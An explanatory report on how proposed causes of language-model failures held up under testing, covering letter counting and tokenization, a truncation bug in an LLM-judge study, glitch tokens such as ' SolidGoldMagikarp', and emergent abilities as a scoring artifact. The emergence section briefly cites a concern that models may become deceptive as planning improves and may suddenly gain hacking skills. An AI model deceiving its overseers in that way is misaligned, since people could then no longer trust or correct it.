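# Proposed failure mechanisms in language models that were later weakened or explained away

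## Phenomena, mechanisms and the ways an explanation can fail

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Users and researchers have found many strange failures in these models, and have often proposed causes long before anyone could look inside a model to check. One famous proposal is that certain odd strings, called glitch tokens, make a model behave erratically because they rarely appeared in its training data. Another is that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, though critics attributed the suddenness to the way the abilities were scored. A third, the Waluigi effect, is that training a chatbot to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Later work confirmed some proposals and weakened others, and in a few cases the behaviour itself disappeared when it was measured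 better.

### How a language model is made and used

A developer first builds a tokenizer, a program that splits text into units called tokens. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. For example, "picture" is one token, while "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic" (*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, 2025). The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the individual bytes (roughly, the characters) of a sample of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The resulting vocabulary is fixed before the model's training begins (Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The model receives tokens rather than letters, and it represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding.

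In the next stage, the model is trained to predict an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. The result is commonly called a base model, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

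Part of that further training is fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A newer variant rewards answers that pass a check by a program, for instance in mathematics or coding.

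To generate text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) explains that deployed models do not always pick the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how widely the picks vary. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, even if nothing has changed. The context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once, has grown from a few thousand to as many as a million, but models do not use all of that text equally well.

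A fault could enter at any of these steps, and from the outside the result may look much the same.

### Three claims in one sentence

The familiar complaint that language models can't count the r's in "strawberry" because they process tokens instead of letters usually combines three claims. The first describes the phenomenon, which is the behaviour without any view about its cause. Here, models miscount letters at some measurable rate. The second proposes a mechanism, the process that supposedly produces the behaviour, which in this case is the splitting of text into tokens. The third, implied by the word "can't", is an extrapolation that other models will fail in the same way and will go on failing for as long as they use tokens.

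Each of these needs its own evidence. *CharBench* (2025) tested a range of models on counting and locating characters. The models averaged 50.3%, so they did have trouble with these tasks in 2025. That figure is not evidence that tokenization caused the errors, and it is only weak evidence of how a later model would do.

This report uses four terms for what happens to such claims under testing. A claim is *dissolved* if its phenomenon disappears when measured properly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), four models appeared strongly biased because they never chose "unknown" on a test of social bias, but the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. A claim is *re-explained* if its phenomenon is real but has a different cause. The horse Clever Hans did stamp out correct answers to sums, but he was responding to his trainer's unwitting cues. Summerfield, Luettgau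 and colleagues (2025) retell his story in *Lessons from a Chimp* as a warning to researchers who study deception in AI.

*Narrowed* describes a claim that is true only under tighter conditions than first stated. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) found that DeepSeek favoured answers with a bullet point in front, but only when the answers were long. It chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when answers had sixteen words or more, and less than half the time when they had one or two. *Held* describes a claim whose phenomenon and proposed cause both survive. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the old suspicion that models do sums badly partly because of how the tokenizer groups digits. Regrouping the digits raised one model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

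### A stable number with a faulty source

Ballı also reports a much larger failure in the study that produced the bullet-point result, one that counts against the study's own earlier conclusions. Nearly every step that led to it was reasonable.

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and Ballı wanted to measure the biases of such judges in Turkish and English. For each item, the judge had to pick a faithful answer over a false one. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval. For the Turkish pairs, Ballı had a language model, DeepSeek, write both answers from encyclopedia passages.

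One judge, GLM-5.2, picked correctly about 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish. A first run with 50 Turkish items had given 54%, and the 64% comes from a run with 500 items (95% confidence interval 60% to 68%). The other two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, scored 99% and 85% on the same items, which matched their general competence in Turkish.

Ballı then looked for an explanation, first checking whether GLM's tokenizer split Turkish into smaller pieces than the others did. It split Turkish the least, so the tokenizer didn't seem to be the cause. The developer's technical reports described training text that was mostly Chinese and English, and a later test suite devoted to coding and agent tasks, so limited exposure to Turkish looked like a plausible cause. Finally, Ballı considered the answers being judged. DeepSeek's Turkish answers averaged about two words, against about forty-five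 for Gemini's. Ballı reasoned that very short answers give a judge little information and so should hurt the weakest judge most, which matched the order of the scores.

Ballı also ran an experiment in which Gemini wrote a second set of items while the judges and the task stayed the same. GLM scored 61% on 200 items written by DeepSeek and 100% on the items written by Gemini. The effect now seemed to depend on the pairing of writer and judge, and this became the study's central finding.

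Ballı then read about twenty of the DeepSeek items and found them unusable. By count, 81.0% began with a conversational filler, such as the Turkish for "of course", and broke off. In another 12.2%, the "false" answer was identical to the true one, so a judge could only choose correctly by luck. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments. The program limited output to five tokens, which was enough for a judge replying "A" or "B", but it applied the same limit when DeepSeek wrote the answers. Gemini wrote its answers through separate code with a limit of roughly 4,000 tokens.

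Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens for writing, told the writer to leave out introductory phrases, and ran the test again.

| Turkish items written by DeepSeek | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of false answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's selection accuracy | 61% (200 items) | 100% (80 items) |
| DeepSeek's accuracy on its own items | 88% | 100% |

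The claim dissolved. GLM had no deficit in Turkish on this task, and the elaborate account of it explained nothing. (Strictly, the repair changed two things at once, the limit and the instructions, but a five-token cap is explanation enough for answers that stop after two words.)

The stable number was misleading because a confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary if more items were drawn from the same source, not whether the source is sound. All 500 items had passed through the same five-token limit, so a larger sample only gave a more precise estimate of how GLM handles broken items. The experiment had a subtler flaw, because swapping the writer also changed which piece of code set the length limit. The result was real, but this unintended change caused it.

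Ballı argues that no mechanical check can tell a truncated answer from one that is merely short, and so recommends reading fifteen to twenty raw items from each source before computing anything. If 30% of items are faulty, a random sample of thirteen has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item, but if only 10% are faulty, the same chance requires a sample of forty-four. The advice is good, but the claim that no mechanical check can work seems slightly too strong, because comparing the two answers would have caught the 12.2% of cases where they were identical. The two-word average was also known by the third layer of the explanation, but it was added to the theory as a finding about judges and did not lead to a check of the text.

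Similar faults have appeared in other studies. Gringras, whose unrelated study found the missing answer options in the test of social bias, also saw a gap of 48 percentage points between two software frameworks. Much of the gap came from a scoring program that mistook the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence for a multiple-choice answer, and fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. Reading the raw outputs exposed this fault too. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a bug had a modest effect on the numbers but reversed the paper's main conclusion.

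### What an intervention adds

Even when a phenomenon is real, its cause may be hard to find because several mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A model might miscount letters because tokens obscure the spelling, or because it loses track when there is a lot to count. Long words tend to have both more tokens and more letters, so the failure rate alone is consistent with both explanations.

Statistics can partly separate the effect of token count from that of other factors, such as word length. Across 39 model configurations on spelling tasks, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success fell as word length increased with token count held constant (a partial correlation of −0.446), and fell much less as token count increased with length held constant (−0.110). In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*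 (2026), where models counted the items in a list, every model did better on random strings than on the comparison lists, even where the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Both results are evidence against the simple idea that more tokens mean more errors, but they come from comparing different words or lists, which may also differ in other ways.

An intervention changes the supposed cause itself and checks whether the behaviour changes with it. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes to turn loose phrases such as "a tokenisation error" into tests of this kind. The proposal divides the running of a model into stages that an experimenter can alter separately: the input and its tokens, the internal computation, the choice of the next token, and the text generated so far. For each stage one compares the average error rate on the same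 tasks with and without the alteration:

Δ = error rate without the change − error rate with the change

If Δ differs from zero, the system is sensitive to that change. "A tokenisation error" is then a counterfactual claim that the model would have made fewer mistakes if it had received the same text in different tokens.

Boman also shows why the usual argument about letters is incomplete. The number of r's in a text is the sum of the r's in its tokens. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the count is one plus two. A model could in principle store the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary and add them up, so tokens need not destroy the information. The argument therefore depends on whether a trained model uses that information. Boman suggests three tests: giving the model the same string in different tokens; varying the length and the number of repeated letters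 while keeping the token count steady; and placing a correct or deliberately corrupted spelling in the text before the model answers. The paper reports no experiments.

Zheng and colleagues had already run the different-tokens test, however. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same string, and they gave models splits that the tokenizer would never produce. Because the text stays the same, any change in the output must come from the segmentation, as *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) notes of its own similar design. Typing hyphens between the letters would not isolate this effect, because it also changes the text. With one token per character, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on letter counting rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so tokenization does matter, but the change removed only about a fifth of the errors. That may understate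 its role, since the same model lost about a fifth of its general benchmark performance when it received text one character at a time. The evidence from arithmetic is clearer. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, removed more than half of the errors.

As Boman notes, a nonzero Δ doesn't prove that the altered stage is the only cause, or even the main one. Changing the tokens changes everything downstream of them. Results can also improve for a reason the experimenter didn't intend, as happened when Ballı swapped the writers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from multilingual reasoning, where altering a model's internal representation of language can raise its accuracy simply because the model starts to answer in English or Chinese. The alteration that had looked best for accuracy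 did worse once the output language counted as part of the task.

An intervention on one model also doesn't show how other models would respond. Zheng and colleagues tested three fine-tuned models on text split into single characters. Averaged over twenty benchmarks, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% of their usual performance. Base models given similar input produced garbled, misspelt text. Researchers who had tested only the best fine-tuned model would have concluded that the choice of tokens hardly matters, while tests on base models alone would have led them to conclude that a model needs its usual tokens.

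## Glitch tokens and the untrained vocabulary

Many glitch tokens are usernames, bits of code or word fragments. The usual explanation, a lack of training, has held up well in tests, but it accounts for less of the behaviour that made these tokens famous than people tend to assume.

### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two researchers on the SERI-MATS training programme, were clustering the embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and GPT-J, an independent model that uses the same 50,257 tokens. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting it to resemble the words around it. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). They found little about the strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which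 repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute".

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They asked it to repeat strings, using twelve wordings of the request and a temperature of zero, so that the model should always pick its most likely token. Some answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model returned "You're a jerk", and " guiActiveUn" sometimes gave "You are a banana." When Watkins added "immediately!" to the request for " petertodd", the model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" letter by letter.

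They then tested every token in the vocabulary with such requests and narrowed the failures down to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group was mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT returned as "physics".

The failure to repeat was easy to confirm, but the insults were harder to reproduce. A commenter on the original post reproduced the substitutions and the answers that broke off early, but not the insults or the ominous remarks. The commenter's examples came from ChatGPT, whereas the insults had come from davinci-instruct-beta. In that model, swapping single quotation marks for double ones could change the whole answer. The published examples were also memorable ones picked from many thousands of outputs. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of the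 outputs contained " newcom", an unprompted but harmless fragment of "newcomer".

### The centre of the cloud, and the moon goddess

Because the tokens were found by their position among the embeddings, position was an obvious explanation for their behaviour. Many of them lay very near the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, though Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed that they lay nearest the origin, where every number in the embedding is zero. In GPT-J, they measured " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token was about 1.003 away. They suggested that this closeness might make a token hard to repeat.

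The smallest GPT-2 showed the same pattern, but in the largest, GPT2-xl, the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the centroid as possible. GPT2-xl repeated them somewhat better than the other two models, which fits the suggestion, but it still did noticeably worse on them than on ordinary strings. Tokens at either extreme can evidently cause errors, so closeness to the centroid can't be the general cause.

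Other readers were more interested in what the tokens seemed to mean. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, collected large numbers of outputs for that one string. The model davinci-instruct-beta produced bleak poems and words such as "tyrant", "antagonist" and "nihilist". When asked for a poem about " petertodd", a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, mostly wrote about other characters. Of 2,000 such poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", often described as a moon goddess, 485 mentioned " Skydragon", and 12 mentioned " petertodd". Some people saw these outputs as signs of hidden personas or archetypes inside the model, and one commenter recommended " petertodd" to anyone interested in Jungian shadows.

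Part of the mythology has an ordinary origin. Leilan and Skydragon are characters in a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, and Watkins reports that another researcher found mangled text dumps connected with the game in the public part of the corpus used to build the tokenizer. The model could easily have learned to associate names that appeared together in those files. Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer, and some of the " petertodd" poems were about cryptocurrency.

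Some of the drama also came from the wording of the prompts. A commenter on the follow-up post gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described the list as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state, and asked for a sentence in it. The answer began "I am a powerful being". The same prompt without the tokens produced "I am a sentient being". One output from each prompt proves little, but any claim about a token's hidden character needs this comparison.

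### How a string gets a token without getting any training

Rumbelow and Watkins had also offered a "possible, partial explanation" that the tokenizer's sample of text contained material that the model's training text did not. The order of merges in byte-pair encoding shows how this could produce a useless token. After each merge, the program gives the new token the next free number, replaces the pair with it throughout the sample, and recounts all the pairs.

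GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens: the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 tokens created by merges, and one marker for the end of a text. The merged tokens are numbered in the order they were created. The merging procedure never removes a token, even if a later merge leaves it unused.

A comment under the original post gives a neat example. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. Suppose, with invented counts, that the sample contains " TheNitromeFan" 500 times, already cut into " The", "Nitrome" and "Fan", and that " TheNitrome" never occurs without "Fan". The program merges " The" and "Nitrome" when 500 is the highest count left. The new token is followed by "Fan" 500 times, so that pair is now level with the highest count and becomes the next merge. Every " TheNitrome" in the sample then disappears into the longer token. In general,

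uses left for the short token = occurrences of the short string − occurrences inside longer tokens

which here is 500 − 500 = 0. If " TheNitrome" had appeared 800 times, 300 of them without "Fan", the second merge would have had to wait until the program had worked down from 800 to 500, and the two numbers would be further apart.

Consecutive numbers are therefore a good hint that the shorter token is a leftover. The shorter token can also be a leftover when the gap is wide, because several longer tokens can split its occurrences between them. For example, " practition" is number 17,629, well before " practitioners" at 24,068 and " practitioner" at 32,110. Yet it appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines.

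Leftovers explain " TheNitrome" but not " TheNitromeFan", the longest token in its chain. According to the same comment, neither token occurs in OpenWebText. The likely source is r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting one number after another. Commenters on the post found " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" on its leaderboard, whose members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”*, points to a user named davidjl123 with 163,477 posts there. Usernames repeated that often could easily become tokens. A sensible guess is that OpenAI then filtered comments that contained only a number out of the training text, which would have left the tokens in the vocabulary with almost nothing to train them.

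During training, a token's embedding changes in response to the text only when the token appears in it. If it never appears, the embedding keeps roughly the random numbers it started with. A model also stores a second list of numbers for each token, the output vector, which it uses to score the token as a possible continuation:

score of token v = h · w_v

where h is the model's internal state and w_v is the output vector. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the rest. A token that never comes next only ever goes down. The model thus receives near-random numbers when someone types the string, and it has also had a great deal of practice at not producing it. Together these account for the two halves of the original phenomenon, the confusion and the failure to repeat.

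Two prompts quoted under *SolidGoldMagikarp II* suggest that the token, rather than the text, caused the failure. When a user put "rawdownload" in quotation marks, ChatGPT received the single token 30,905 and repeated it as "LL". Without the marks, the tokenizer included the preceding space and split the string into " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated it correctly. Another commenter objected that the quotation marks themselves might have affected the output, but Watkins replied that the pattern held across many variants of the prompt.

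### Looking for untrained tokens in the weights

If this account is right, researchers should be able to find glitch tokens from a model's weights, without trying strange strings by hand. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, did this for 24 models with public weights. They ranked each model's tokens by how untrained they looked, then prompted the model with the top 2% to check whether those tokens were in fact untrained.

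For most models their indicator was the length of the input embedding, which depends on a training setting called weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step to discourage extreme values. If it applies to an embedding that the text never touches, then after t steps at a constant learning rate

embedding = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting embedding

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Over a long training run this goes towards zero. Rumbelow and Watkins's abandoned guess about the origin is thus close to the truth for models trained this way.

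Developers apply weight decay in different ways. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used none, and its untrained embeddings did not shrink towards zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, and the untrained ones shrank towards zero. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related open models, decay affected only the weights in use at each step, so untrained embeddings stayed small without vanishing. The final position of an untrained token's embedding therefore depends on the training recipe, which helps explain the conflicting results about the centroid.

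Some models, including GPT-2, use one set of numbers both as input embeddings and as output vectors. The constant lowering of scores then moves the embedding even if the token never appears. Since all untrained tokens get much the same push, they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors u of tokens known to be unused, and measured how far each token's vector w pointed away from that average:

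distance = 1 − (w · u) / (|w| |u|)

Tokens with a small distance were treated as suspects. Each was tested with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token a near-certain continuation, and was confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all of them.

OLMo's training data is public, so for version 1.7 the researchers could also compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in it. The two matched closely, from tokens that never appeared to some of the most common in the language. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed only 191, and more than nine in ten of those were already on the 2% shortlist.

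Typically, 5% to 50% of the shortlisted tokens failed, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The most persuasive comparison is between models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text.

| Model | Tokenizer | Training text compared with the tokenizer's sample | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Closer | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | Further removed | 200 / 999 |
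| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Further removed | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | Same dataset | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | Different dataset | 178 / 993 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the confirmation test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The string and its token number are identical in all three, so the problem arose during training. These comparisons are between finished models that also differ in other ways. Size or length of training probably matters, since Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800 with the same vocabulary. Still, the eighteenfold difference between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is hard to explain without the change in training text.

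StarCoder2, a code-writing model, provides the missing evidence about where such tokens come from, because the text sample used to build its tokenizer is also public. Land and Bartolo traced several long junk tokens to one document showing how long a Java variable name can be. Others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect. A single file can put a string into the vocabulary if it repeats the string often.

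### Newer models and a much wider definition

A new tokenizer removes one set of glitch tokens but tends to introduce another. Land and Bartolo found strings that caused errors in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which had a different tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled " ForCanBeConverted", while GPT-4o mishandled other tokens, apparently from Chinese advertisements. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) links to a similar survey of two Chinese models, which sometimes read " Nameeee" as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

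*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The evidence for those two models is anecdotal. It consists of a LessWrong post and a bug report on OpenAI's forum about an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes. Tang and colleagues also tested every token in ten models with public weights. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that definition, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

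Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. That is 0.43% of the vocabulary, about a fortieth of the new figure. Most of the difference must come from the two studies counting different things.

| Tokens that the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| failed to repeat | 11,733 | 16,884 |
| repeated correctly but failed to spell | 4,846 | 6,822 |
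| failed only to count | 5,447 | 5,745 |
| All labelled glitch tokens | 22,026 | 29,451 |

Across the ten models, 45% of the labelled tokens passed the repetition test. Calling these glitch tokens stretches the term well beyond cases like " SolidGoldMagikarp". A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, especially if the word is long. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures are specific to particular tokens rather than a general weakness at counting. That is a fair point, but length and unusual spelling also vary between tokens and could explain the failures. Showing that the failures come from under-training would require comparing them with how often the tokens occurred in training, as Land and Bartolo did for OLMo.

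Even the repetition failures are a mixed group. One of Tang and colleagues' examples is "rastructure", a fragment of "infrastructure" that models merely confuse, as they do "ysics". Tang and colleagues count a failure when a single answer doesn't match the token exactly, whereas Land and Bartolo required the token's probability to stay below 1% on several prompts. A model that silently completes a broken word therefore fails the newer test by Tang and colleagues, although most users would find the completion helpful.

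The repair is the more valuable part of the study because it intervenes on the supposed cause. Zheng and colleagues had already shown that models can often read text split into unusual tokens. Tang and colleagues used this finding to replace each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model.

Deleting the merges that create glitch tokens, the obvious repair, raised Llama's total share of failing tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. It repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, because later merges can depend on the deleted ones. If the tokenizer can't build "rastructure", it can't go on to build "Infrastructure" from it, so a normal token becomes unreachable.

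GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer's merges unchanged and changes only the token IDs passed to the model. For each glitch token, it searches for promising ways to split the string into normal tokens, tries up to eight of them on test prompts, and keeps the best one if it also passes a separate check. It repaired 85.10% of the labelled glitch tokens on average. It broke no normal tokens in the test because, by design, it never replaces them.

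The average repair rate was 82.24% for tokens that had failed repetition, which is the more relevant figure for the original phenomenon. These repairs left the text unchanged, so in most cases the failure came from the way the token entered the model. The spelling and counting repairs are less informative because splitting a word can make its letters easier to count even if the model has learned the whole word well, as the earlier tests with one token per character suggest. The repair rate also depended on the search, since simply splitting each token back into the two pieces it was merged from repaired only 38% to 44% on three models.

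GlitchEdit, another method in the same comparison, keeps the token but blends its embedding with those of normal neighbours. It repaired 58.39% of glitch tokens on average. Since neither the text nor the token number changed, this is more direct evidence that the embedding itself often causes the problem. It doesn't show whether a lack of training spoiled the embedding in each case.

### Too little training or too much

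Strange vocabulary doesn't always mean rare vocabulary. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked at the output vectors of three models and sorted them into directions by strength, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Tokens that contribute little to any strong direction get a low score:

score of token v = Σ s_k |u_vk|

where s_k is the strength of direction k and u_vk is the token's share in it. In GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the low scorers included a dense group of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases. The web is full of such spam, but in this model it looks under-trained. It probably went the way of the r/counting usernames: common in the tokenizer's sample and rare in the training text.

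In Miyashita's contrasting case, Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strong directions contained words that Miyashita considers unfit to print. They were present both before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant. Miyashita infers that these words were over-represented in training. If so, more training on them would entrench them. The remedy would therefore be the opposite of the one for glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which should become less strange with more training.

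However, a strong direction is weak evidence that the training data contained a lot of the matching text. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found that words with the long s, an old letter resembling an f, dominated the strongest direction, and concluded that Google had trained the model on many old books. Land and Bartolo found tokens with the same letter in the earlier Gemma models, but listed them as under-trained. Their account of output vectors could explain both observations. Training pushes all untrained tokens the same way, so a large group of them would form a tight cluster with a strong direction. Qwen's unprintable words were scattered, so this objection may not apply to them, but only the training data could confirm that they appeared in it too often.

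### Why "distribute"?

Watkins wrote early on that machine-learning theory might explain why token 37,444, " petertodd", caused erratic behaviour, "but not why it caused this kind of erratic behaviour". He was right, because under-training predicts that a model will handle a token badly, but not that one token will produce an insult and another a moon goddess.

Some of the outputs make sense once the source of the token is known. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", which is less strange given that the username had appeared mostly among numbers. Most glitch tokens are under-trained, but a few occurrences in the training data may still leave a weak association. That would also be consistent with the references to cryptocurrency in the " petertodd" poems.

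The scoring formula suggests how a fixed substitution might arise. Imagine that the model's internal state points exactly along the output vector of token A. Token B still gets the higher score if

|w_B| cos θ > |w_A|

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With a long enough vector for B, the state best suited to A would produce B every time. This could account for a stable error like "distribute", but it has little to offer on the subject of poems. The substitutions also changed with the model. ChatGPT repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" at first, as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it simply stopped at the opening quotation mark.

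The outputs were also partly systematic. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compares the odd responses to glitch tokens from GPT-3 base models with those from versions tuned to follow instructions. The responses were correlated closely enough to match tuned models with the base models they came from. So at least some of the oddity came from the original training on text and survived later tuning.

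OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models in January 2024 without having released their weights, so nobody outside the company can now trace how the token " petertodd" led to output about the world of madness. Researchers can still use public models to study how such tokens produce their outputs. One commenter proposed shifting a token's embedding a little at a time and mapping where the model can no longer repeat the token. Researchers could also record what the model produces instead, and whether neighbouring points give similar answers.

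## Emergent abilities: the argument that the metric makes the jump

By 2022 researchers had noticed that large models sometimes showed emergent abilities, meaning that they succeeded at tasks on which every smaller model had scored close to zero. Many thought this meant that something in the models changed abruptly with size. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that the jump came from how the tasks were scored.

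### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that such an ability therefore cannot be predicted by extending the performance curve of the smaller models. Size here usually means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the amount of computation used to train it.

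The best-known example is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3 got less than 1% of these problems right with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, so increasing the size was enough.

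These examples are both sharp (the score rises over a narrow range of model sizes) and unpredictable (nobody knew beforehand where the rise would come). Either property can occur without the other. Water freezes sharply at a known temperature, and an ability could improve slowly from a starting point that nobody foresaw. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the formal definition doesn't mention suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly exclude abilities that arrive gradually.

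Emergence mattered for safety because a dangerous ability might appear the way addition had. A developer could test a small model, find no skill at hacking, and then train a larger one that had it. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, worried that hacking skills could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected models to become deceptive as they got better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. He estimated that new capabilities took between six months and five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often needed years or decades to react.

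The observation is a jump in a score. The proposed mechanism is that the model changes abruptly at some critical size, and the extrapolation is that harmful abilities will appear just as abruptly.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed a different mechanism. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a model with N parameters they assume

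loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. They chose this formula for illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on its exact shape. Turning the loss back into a probability gives

p = e^(−loss)

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which awards a point only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, then

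accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead. It counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and its average is roughly L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
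|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 6.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The loss falls by a factor of four or five from each row to the next, so under the scaling law these models would be about evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale usually used to plot model size. The step from the first row to the second removes more than four errors per answer but adds only 11 percentage points of accuracy. The next step removes one and a half errors and adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the first model couldn't do the task at all.

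GPT-3's three-digit sums fit the formula fairly well. A rise in accuracy from 8% to 80% implies that the loss fell about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold, whatever the value of L. A smooth curve through those two points gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, and the measured scores below that size were under 1%. This is only a loose check, because two points fix the curve and the third is an upper limit.

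In the formula, multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as changing c, so a longer answer moves the accuracy curve towards larger models without making it steeper on the logarithmic scale. This shift brings the flat early part of the curve into the range of sizes that researchers test. The steepness depends on α, which describes how fast the loss falls for that task.

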